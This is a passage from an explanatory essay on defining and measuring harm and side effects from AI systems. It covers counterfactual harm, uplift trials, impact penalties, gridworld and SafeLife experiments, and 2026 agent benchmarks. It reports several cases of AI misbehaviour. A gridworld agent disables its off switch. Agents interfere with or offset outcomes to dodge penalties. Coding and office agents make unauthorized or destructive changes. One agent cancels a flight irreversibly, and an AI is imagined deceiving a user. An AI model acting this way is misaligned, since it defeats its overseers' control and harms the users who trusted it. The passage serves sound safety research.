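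Penalizing counterfactual harm differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, Alice has money in the stock market, and an AI assistant can increase, reduce or cancel her investment, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalizes variance never chooses the guaranteed $10, because the trade doesn't reduce her exposure to the market's ups and downs. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalizes counterfactual harm never lowers Alice's expected return, because it isn't penalized for losses the market would have caused anyway.

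Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to the dosing of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model of data from randomized trials. They took a dose of zero as the default, so a patient suffered harm if her symptoms would have improved more without the drug. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with *λ* set to 100 the best dose fell to 17.3. A somewhat lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90 percent while giving up only 2 percent of the improvement.

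These figures are calculations, and no patient took the lower dose to test them. They also depend on the model's assumptions about how each treated patient would have fared untreated. A trial can show how many people recover with a drug and how many recover without it, but not both results for the same person. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that answering such questions requires a causal model as well as data.

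### Causes and defaults

The approach of Beckers and colleagues is to build causation into the definition of harm. They use an account of actual causation, the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome, that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. It has three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some other facts (possibly none) such that, if we keep them as they actually were and replace the event with an alternative, the outcome changes.
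3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

If we keep no other facts fixed, the second condition is the familiar test of whether the outcome would have happened without the event. Keeping some facts fixed solves preemption. In an example from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have died even without the heart attack. But the cannonball didn't in fact kill him. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

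Under their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than the alternative outcome in the second condition and also worse than a default level of utility. Robin had no reason to expect the golf clubs, so his default is having none, and Batman did not harm him by keeping them. If Robin were Batman's caddy and got a new set every season, his default would include the clubs, and Batman would have harmed him. Likewise, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where waiters do not expect one.

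A harm is strict only if the person would not have been worse off without the action that caused it. Suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary car within eight seconds unless it swerves. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and Bob is hurt. Beckers and colleagues give this injury a utility of 0.5, the worse injury from a collision 0, and no injury 1. If we hold fixed the fact that no collision happened, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because without it he would have ended up with 0. Bob insists that he could have avoided both accidents if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes this option, the harm is strict. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which options the car had, and the definition does not settle who is right.

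Beckers and colleagues regard the freedom to choose the default as a strength, but it is also a weakness, because a company under investigation and its accusers will each prefer the default that suits them. This weakness hardly matters for deaths in a blackout, since everyone can agree that people are entitled to survive the winter.

The two teams have criticized each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues point out that under Richens and colleagues' definition, taking the default action never counts as harm. If a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to the drug, the doctor has harmed the patient. But if following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful, and that it cannot handle continuous quantities such as doses.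 Both criticisms seem fair. The formula is better suited to measuring expected harm before a decision, and the causal definition to working out afterwards what harmed whom. Beckers and colleagues extended their definition to amounts of harm in a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

Neither definition divides an outcome among several causes that were all needed for it. Beebee and Kaiserman do this according to how close each cause came to being sufficient by itself. A cause's share is the probability of the outcome given that cause and the background conditions, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes. Suppose a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, and the rain 0.18.

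This method can assign a contribution to a minister's vote even when the vote made no difference to the outcome. If she is influential and her colleagues tend to vote as she does, her vote contributed more than theirs. A contribution of 0.82 does not mean that a cause produced 82 percent of the deaths, because the causes produced the whole outcome together. The figures also depend heavily on circumstances. Beebee and Kaiserman note that driving munitions to the front can contribute a lot to a threat in one situation and very little in another.

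### Uplift

AI risk assessments make the counterfactual comparison by considering uplift, the ability to cause harm that a technology gives someone beyond what she would have without it. Marginal risk is the resulting increase in expected harm. DeepMind's threshold for AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, is a limit on marginal risk.

A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with an AI system or without one, but a randomized trial can compare similar groups of people who do each. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working alone on five tasks that together model how a biologist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly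 assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with the models succeeded and 55.3 percent of those without them did (p = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). People with the models also got further through the work and were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the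 success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

The results do not rule out uplift from the models. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its upper limit of 2.62 is more informative, though it applies to an average novice on an average task. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

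The result also depends on the baseline. A novice can do a good deal with just the internet, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues blocked every language model they knew of in the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines, so the trial measured the effect of having such models compared with having none.

A company that asks what its own model adds to those already available uses a different baseline, and may run into overdetermination. Suppose three companies release equally capable models, any one of which would let a novice carry out an attack she could not manage alone. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing to what the other two make possible, even though together they have made the attack possible. Parfit would have us assess the three releases as a group, which in practice means comparing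 the world that has these models with one that has none.

### Forty-two deaths or sixty

In the power-grid example, the group had a 30 percent chance of causing the same harm without the agent, which amounts to an expected 18 deaths and $0.36 billion in damage. Subtracting these from the actual harm leaves 42 excess deaths and $0.84 billion in excess damage. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives the same figure for deaths if we count each life as one unit and take the group without its agent as the default. The 60 victims would have had a 70 percent chance of living, so the expected number of excess deaths is 0.7 times 60, or 42.

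This figure is an average and doesn't correspond to a particular set of victims. Either the group would have brought the grid down by other means and the agent made no difference to the death toll, or the group would have failed and the agent caused 60 deaths. The figure also assumes that both attacks would have killed the same people. If the other attack would have killed 60 different people, the agent's attack harmed all 60 of its actual victims and, with a probability of 30 percent, spared 60 others. The expected harm is then 60 and the expected benefit is 18. The net loss is still 42, but the formula counts the harm and the benefit separately.

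Beckers and colleagues' definition gives a harm of 60 deaths in either case. The group did not actually attack by other means. If we hold that fixed and remove the agent's attack, the 60 people survive the winter, so the attack caused their deaths and left them worse off than under any reasonable default. The 30 percent chance doesn't change this result, just as the cannonball doesn't change whether the heart attack killed Batman.

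If nobody else was seriously injured, the total harm is above New York's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the excess harm is below both. Unless a law states its baseline, it is therefore unclear whether an event of this size qualifies. California's test is whether a model will "materially contribute" to deaths, which seems closer to counting all 60.

Someone deciding whether to release the agent needs to know how much harm withholding it would prevent. Even 42 may be too high for this purpose, because it assumes the attack succeeds. If the agent had only a 50 percent chance of bringing down the grid, it would have raised the expected toll from 18 deaths to 30, an increase of 12. But an investigator who wants to know what killed the people in the city would count all 60 deaths.

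## Side effects and the loss of reachable states

To calculate counterfactual harm, we need to know how good each outcome would be for the people it affects, but the designer of an AI agent often knows only what she wants it to do. She can reward it for carrying a box across a room, but this reward doesn't discourage it from breaking a vase on the way. She could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room may also contain a lamp, a sleeping cat and an open bottle of ink, and she could never list everything the agent should leave alone. A side effect is a change that an agent causes but that its task did not require.

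In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues named side effects as one of several problems in AI safety. Several research groups then tried penalizing an agent for any change to its surroundings, an approach that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) review in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. People have already arranged their homes, offices and cities to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for will probably make things worse. With such a penalty, the designer has to describe only the task. People may also agree about impact more easily than about value. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, remark that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful, whatever each thought of it.

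Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein made an early proposal of this kind in 2017. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the designer picks billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and the agent must leave them roughly as they would have been if nobody had switched it on. Choosing the features is difficult. An agent that measured impact by the amount of matter it moved might work out that its actions had slightly unbalanced the Earth and would shift the planets' orbits within a billion years, and by that measure killing every human being would be a trivial change.

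### Reward minus a penalty

Later proposals come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, including the agent's position and whether the vase is whole. An action takes the agent from one state to the next. A reward is a number the designer assigns to taking a given action in a given state. Doing nothing is also an action, and it has the same effect as switching the agent off for a moment.

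Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the action led to, and *s′* is the baseline state. The deviation *d* measures how far *s* is from *s′*, and the weight *β* determines how heavily *d* counts against the reward.

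Suppose a vase stands on the agent's shortest route. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain from arriving a few steps earlier, so the agent walks around it. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, which is just as irreversible, but the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. A strict rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase but would also prevent the agent from making omelettes.

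### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent's task is only to reach a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. When the customer eats the sushi, the world moves away from its starting state and the agent receives a penalty, which it can avoid by taking the sushi off the belt. This behavior, called interference, can arise whenever something other than the agent changes the world.

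The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will smash when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. The agent therefore collects the reward for lifting the vase off, then puts it back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

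Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for lifting the vase, when it collects the reward. From the next step on, the vase is safe in the baseline as well, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

A direct comparison of this kind misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks only later, when the broken vase is already part of the baseline. To catch such effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate two futures and compare them step by step. In one, the agent takes its latest action and then stays idle. In the other, it skips that action and stays idle. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

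### Counting lost states

The deviation from the baseline also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues measure how much harder it has become to reach each state the agent could have reached from the baseline. A simpler measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state itself, reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another 99.

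The reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*, written *R*(*x*; *y*), is *γ* to the power *N*, where *N* is the number of steps on the quickest route and *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. (If chance affects the route, *R* is the highest expected value the agent can achieve.) With *γ* at 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With *γ* at 1, which means no discounting, every state the agent can certainly reach scores 1, however long the journey. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

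*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max{0, *R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*)}

The sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S*, and |*S*| is the number of states. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count, so an agent cannot offset closing off some states by opening up others.

For example, a room has one vase, which is either whole or broken, and an agent that stands on the left or the right, so there are four states. The agent is currently on the left and the vase is whole. The agent can walk across or knock the vase over from where it stands. The table shows the reachability of each state without discounting.

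| State | If the agent does nothing | After it breaks the vase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole, agent on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vase whole, agent on the right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vase broken, agent on the left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken, agent on the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Breaking the vase makes two of the four states permanently unreachable, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. Walking to the right has a deviation of 0, because the agent can walk back. With *γ* at 0.9 and one step for each action, the deviation is 0.475 for breaking the vase and 0.0475 for walking to the right. Discounting therefore adds a small penalty for changes that the agent can undo.

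### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. They tried eight weights for each penalty and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent did what its designers wanted, and 0 means it did what they feared.

In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route involves pushing it permanently into a corner. An agent with no penalty took this route and scored 0. An agent penalized for making the baseline state unreachable did the same, because it could not restore the exact original arrangement whichever way it pushed the box. An agent with a relative reachability penalty took the longer route and scored close to 1 under all three baselines.

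The restaurant and the vase produced a different pattern. In the restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability lowered the score to 0 with the starting state as the baseline and raised it to almost 1 with either inaction baseline. With the vase, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Discounted relative reachability lowered this to 0 with the ordinary inaction baseline, but every penalty worked well with the stepwise baseline.

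The box experiment therefore shows most clearly that a penalty can prevent damage. In the conveyor belt experiments, the agent mostly behaved well without any penalty, and a badly designed penalty could make its behavior worse. Krakovna and colleagues also chose each penalty's weight using a hidden measure of how well the agent had actually behaved. A designer with such a measure for the real world could reward the agent for it directly and would not need a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept, which seems right.

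A fourth gridworld gave a more worrying result. The agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, an agent penalized only for losses of reachability disabled the switch. An agent also penalized for gains left the switch alone, at least in the discounted and undiscounted versions. But penalizing gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people want.

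### A pencil and a person

The score in the four-state example would be the same if we replaced the vase with a person who is alive or dead. Killing the person puts two of the four states out of reach and scores 0.5. The formula can even rank a trivial loss above a grave one. Suppose a room contains one person and a pencil that can have any of ten lengths, giving 20 states, and an agent can shorten the pencil but not lengthen it. If the pencil starts at full length, grinding it down to a stub leaves only two states reachable and scores 0.9, while killing the person leaves ten and scores 0.5.

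The measure also responds weakly to large amounts of damage. If a room contains 100 vases, each whole or broken, the first one an agent breaks halves the number of reachable states, and each further one halves it again. Breaking one vase therefore scores 0.5, and breaking all 100 scores just under 1. This does distinguish one vase from a hundred, as Krakovna and colleagues wanted, but most people would say that breaking 100 vases does a hundred times as much damage as breaking one, not twice as much.

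Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which an agent could learn from human feedback. That would solve the problem with the pencil, but the weights would have to reflect how much people care about keeping each state available, and the original hope was to avoid needing that information. Lindner and colleagues make the same point with the example of a chemical plant, where an AI system is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a process that releases a small quantity of toxic waste over one that releases a large quantity of oxygen. Increasing the weight on the penalty eventually shuts the plant down, while decreasing it does not remove the risk of poisoning.

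Naiff and Goel accept that a measure of impact has to draw on what people value, but they don't think it needs a full account of human values. It only has to be accurate about low-impact actions, since the agent should avoid all the others. It can also err on the side of caution and rely on rough indicators. For example, if the moon vanished, we could call that high-impact without knowing exactly which of its consequences we minded. This is a reasonable defense of the project, but it means the score won't tell us how bad a disaster was.

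We can see this by scoring the power-grid attack. Suppose the states record whether each of the 60 victims is alive and whether the power is on. Without discounting, the outage adds nothing to the penalty because the power comes back, and the $1.2 billion of property counts only if nobody can replace it. The deaths score almost exactly 1, but a single death would have scored 0.5. If we discount by 1 percent a day, three weeks without power lowers the reachability of a working grid from 1 to 0.81, so the outage now adds to the penalty. The baseline includes the 30 percent chance that the group would have succeeded without the agent. In those cases the victims die even if the agent does nothing, so the average penalty falls to about 0.7.

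This calculation treats the grid as recoverable because engineers can restart it, but the formula concerns what the agent itself can bring about. An agent able to restart the grid would lose very little by shutting it down, even if it then left the city without power. Naiff and Goel raise the general problem that a powerful enough agent can do a great deal of damage while keeping all its own options open.

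### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is a sensible baseline for a cleaning robot, but if an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that, with this baseline, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee on a winding road, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. A better baseline for a car would be to keep following the road, but someone has to work out the equivalent for each task, and Lindner and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem.

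Offsetting is sometimes what we want. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will blow over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so it has no reason to close it. The ordinary inaction baseline would give it a reason to close the door, but would also have it return the other vase to the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task, such as the open door, and keep the results the task was meant to achieve. To do this, it would need to know why someone wanted the task done.

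Small actions can also have large and unpredictable effects, as they do on the weather. If every action leads to a world very different from the baseline, the agent is penalized heavily for all of them and does nothing. Lowering the penalty's weight allows the agent to act, but the penalty may then be too weak to prevent real damage. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the details of what will follow. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested comparing probabilities instead of particular futures, so that an agent would be penalized only for making some outcome more or less likely. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned this idea into a working penalty.

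Even a good penalty needs the right weight. A cautious designer could start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. This is safe only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the range of useful weights may be very small, in which case a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm.

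### Side effects of language-model agents

Calculating relative reachability in full requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible except in very small worlds. An office computer, for example, has more possible states than anyone could list. Many of today's AI agents are language models that run commands, edit files and send messages. Researchers who test them for side effects mostly specify in advance which changes count as damage in each task.

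*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 150 harmless-looking tasks, each with one hidden test for whether the agent did the work and another for a particular kind of damage. One task is to add the contents of a second file to the end of a first, using a script that will not add the same lines twice if run again. An agent met this condition by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change. On average, four leading models completed 95.1 percent of the tasks, but they completed the task and did the damage in 58.2 percent of all cases, and completed it safely in only 37.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks and also did damage most often, at 72.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol did damage least often, at 50.7 percent.

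These figures don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. To build the test, Chen and colleagues had language models reword ordinary tasks, up to five times each, until a weaker agent completed one and caused damage. This produced 1,046 cases, from which they kept the 150 that scored highest for quality. Human reviewers checked 25 of the 150 and judged 84 percent valid, so some of the recorded damage may not be real. The tests also check only the computer's final state for one chosen kind of damage, so they would miss an agent that opened access to private files and later closed it. The results do show that stronger models often repeat the mistakes of weaker ones.

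*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges an agent's changes by whether the user authorized them. It lists the authorized changes for each of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counts any other change as a violation, apart from minor bookkeeping. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage has no permission to comment on the related internal ticket. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs across 11 models. Rates ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

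Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorized change. Many of these involved ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two messages fit the description, and the agent should have asked which one the user meant. Without the ambiguous tasks, the figure falls to 4.1 percent, which is the better estimate of how often an agent that understands its task does something extra. Neither figure reflects how serious the violations were, so a needless comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a confidential message to the wrong customer. The study separately reports that about half of the runs with violations affected someone outside the organization.

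The study also found that when researchers instructed three models to follow a confirmation policy, violations fell by 52 to 71 percent, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Designers of impact penalties face the same trade-off when they choose how heavily to weight the penalty.

Other recent work looks at whether anyone can undo what an agent does. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those it can exactly reverse, those it can make up for at some cost, and those it cannot make up for at all. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses the idea behind reachability without the arithmetic, pointing out that in a task with many steps, an early irreversible action limits which corrections remain possible later.

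Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents notice a reason to stop in time. They built an automated system that generated 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is safe to carry out and the other contains a single reason not to, such as conflicting instructions or a missing detail. An agent has to get both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and 13 of the models scored below 50 percent. In some failures, an agent cancelled a traveller's flight, found that it could not book the replacement, and only then reported the problem. *Revisable by Design* argues that only better tools, not better models, can reduce the harm from irreversible actions. That is true after the flight has been cancelled, but a more careful agent would have looked for a replacement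 before cancelling.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) cite relative reachability as a forerunner and apply a simpler version of it to the tools that agents use. They sorted 536 tools into five classes by how well someone could recover from a successful use. Of the 203 tools that do more than read information, they put 115, or 57 percent, in the least recoverable class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These draft labels depend heavily on judgment. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less recoverable class.

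Their experiments also show why returning to the starting state is a poor test of recovery. If an agent edits a file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and someone restores the saved original, the file is back in its starting state but the colleague's paragraph is gone. Merging the versions kept the paragraph when the two edits were in separate places, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

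## Impact as change in what agents can achieve

People mind losing a vase or a paragraph because they wanted it for something. Alexander Turner builds on this observation in *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of online essays. He argues that an event is a big deal for an agent to the extent that it changes how well the agent can get what it wants.

An agent's attainable utility is how well it could achieve a given goal from its present situation. Suppose your only goal is to reach a gray tile at the far end of a maze, and you find the way permanently blocked. Your attainable utility has fallen, but this feels like a setback only once you understand the maze well enough to realize that you can't reach the tile. Turner therefore ties the feeling of impact to people's beliefs about the world and their own future actions. For example, a new gym next door won't feel significant to someone who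 knows she will never go.

### Pebbles, torture and an asteroid

Impact in this sense is relative to the agent. In *Deducing Impact* (2019), Turner gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are late and to hardly anyone else. He also imagines robots on the planet Pebblia that value only collections of pebbles. When every pebble turns into a block of obsidian, which the robots consider worthless, it is a disaster for them but would only puzzle a human visitor. In a further example, people are being tortured on another distant planet, which matters a great deal to us but not to the robots, because it doesn't affect any pebbles.

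Then an asteroid strikes the Earth. This matters to everyone on Earth, whatever they value. Even a visiting robot is affected, because it can't collect pebbles once it is destroyed. A robot at home on Pebblia loses nothing, but a human living there would still grieve.

Turner distinguishes value impact, which is the effect on agents with particular goals, from objective impact, which is the effect on agents in general. Objective impact hardly depends on what an agent wants, but it can depend on where the agent is. For example, $100 helps almost anyone who finds it but makes no difference to agents in another galaxy. Many events have both kinds of impact. A promotion has value impact for someone who cares about the new job, and objective impact because the extra pay is useful for almost any goal.

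Readers of the essays asked about cases in between, such as a $100 voucher that only one chain of video-game shops accepts. Turner replied that natural events tend to affect either very few kinds of agent or nearly all of them. The voucher suggests that the difference is a matter of degree, which seems to be a problem only if someone needs an exact cutoff.

The example of the tortured people shows that "ability" has a broad meaning here. If their planet is too far away for anyone to help, learning about them doesn't change what we can do. But it lowers the value of the best future we could hope for, which is part of attainable utility. For someone who cares equally about all intrinsic value, Turner's account therefore comes close to Kahane's value impact view. The two accounts differ about the pebbles, which have no intrinsic value on most theories, although losing them is still a disaster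 for the robots.

### The case against measuring the world's state

Relative reachability and most earlier penalties treat impact as a change in the world, which Turner argues is a mistake in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019). If someone jumbled unreachable stars, the physical change would be enormous but nobody would have reason to care, just as with Kahane's planet-moving device. Conversely, we have reason to care about losing our keys or swallowing a pill that makes us approve of murder, even though these events move very little matter.

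Turner also argues from what people believe the world is made of. A $20,000 bonus would feel just as good to someone who had never heard of atoms. But a person who reads a physics book and concludes that love cannot exist, because there are only particles, may no longer know whether anything is a big deal, although the world has not changed. Turner went through such a crisis himself and reports that his sense of impact returned to normal when it ended. This evidence is thin because it rests on introspection and on the reactions of about 20 people he showed his early essays to. He accepts that other minds may work differently.

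Ricardo Meneghin, commenting on Turner's essay, objected that no sensible agent describes the world atom by atom. Its model of the world would give great weight to people and almost none to the air it displaces, so comparing states within that model would give a reasonable measure of impact. This answers the example of the stars well, but it relies on the agent's goals to decide what the model includes. Turner says that counting reachable states, weighted by how much we care about each, is his theory "with extra steps". If so, his argument refutes only measures that weight all states equally, and Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested adding weights.

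Another reader complained that the thesis seemed true by definition, since a "big deal" for someone means something that affects what they want. Turner agreed that it was a tautology, but said it was still worth stating. Almost everyone who had written about impact, he said, began with examples like broken vases and had not acknowledged that an AI system should leave us able to get what we want.

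Turner may have conceded too much. Another reader imagined a planet of aliens, beyond anyone's influence, whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out. If the planet is vaporized, our attainable utility stays the same, but the reader felt that something momentous had happened. Turner felt only that he would have learned a fact, like a taxi driver with no preference among destinations who is told where to go. Two people who understand the thesis can disagree about this case, so the thesis is a substantive claim. The case also resembles Napoleon's, in which great goods and great harms might cancel out and so seem to have no importance. On Turner's account, the explosion can at least count as a catastrophe for the aliens.

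It is less clear whether impact depends on what people can achieve or on what they believe they can achieve. The commenter johnswentworth gave the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI system that protected her believed prospects could deceive her about the ghosts, while one that protected her real prospects would have nothing to protect, since ghosts don't exist. Turner added that the first kind of system might distract a driver who was about to notice a cliff ahead, because noticing it would lower her estimate of her prospects. We clearly need the real prospects to assess disasters, because an asteroid that killed everyone in their sleep would end their prospects without changing their beliefs.

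### A penalty for changing one's own abilities

Turner's account describes why things matter to people. He and his colleagues also turned it into a penalty for artificial agents, called attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent is supposed to do its task without much changing how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent this reward for taking action *a* in state *s*:

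*R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *R* is the reward for the task, *n* is the number of auxiliary goals, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* and from then on pursued goal *i* as well as possible, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. For each goal, the agent compares the reward it could expect after acting with the reward it could expect after doing nothing. Because the formula uses the absolute size of each change, it penalizes gaining an ability as much as losing one.

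Breaking the conveyor belt in a factory, for example, would make it harder for a robot to do what its designers really want. The designers hope that a robot that can still do many other things will also still be able to do what they really want, so that they can correct its instructions later.

We can apply this to the room with one vase, where the agent can stand on the left or the right. Suppose the agent has two auxiliary goals, to have an intact vase and to stand on the right. Ignoring discounting, each goal has a value of 1 if the agent can achieve it and 0 if it cannot. Breaking the vase changes the value of the vase goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the other at 1, so the average change is 1/2. If we add a goal of standing on the left, which the agent can also still achieve, the average falls to 1/3, although the damage is the same. With 97 more goals that do not involve the vase, it would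 be 1/100.

A designer could compensate for this by raising *λ*, but a trivial loss could still outrank a grave one, as the pencil outranked the person under relative reachability. This happens whenever more auxiliary goals depend on the pencil than on the person. Using goals instead of states gives the designer a more natural way to correct the ranking, but she has to know which goals matter.

### SafeLife

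Turner's first tests of the penalty used gridworlds with a few dozen states and many randomly generated goals. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much harder test and noted that neither this penalty nor relative reachability was ready for large, changing environments. SafeLife is a video game based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. Small disturbances can spread in complicated ways, and a level has billions of possible states.

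In the 2020 experiments, the agent earned reward either for building patterns of gray cells in marked places or for removing red cells. The levels also contained green cells, which had no effect on the reward. To score side effects, Turner and colleagues compared the green cells at the end of a game with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing. This score measured change in the world's state, even though the penalty they were testing was based on ability.

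They used a single auxiliary goal, which the agent generated itself. The agent moved at random for its first 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make this number as large as possible. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could do this from different positions. It then trained on its real task for the remaining 3.9 million steps, with a penalty that slowly increased. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

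| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Avoiding side effects did not reduce the agent's reward on three of the four tasks, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that it must. An agent with a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start of the game, did less damage than one with attainable utility preservation on the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, this agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

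The results varied with the randomly generated levels. In further runs of the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 percent. The penalty still helped when every game used a new level. With a large enough *λ*, however, the agent stopped moving.

Surprisingly, one more or less meaningless goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. This would be evidence for something like objective impact. But four or eight goals worked worse than one, which they did not expect because more goals had helped in the small gridworlds. They suspect that the penalty may also have accidentally guided the agent toward its task. The results were promising for 2020, but the game counted only damage to green cells.

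### When losing ability is a catastrophe

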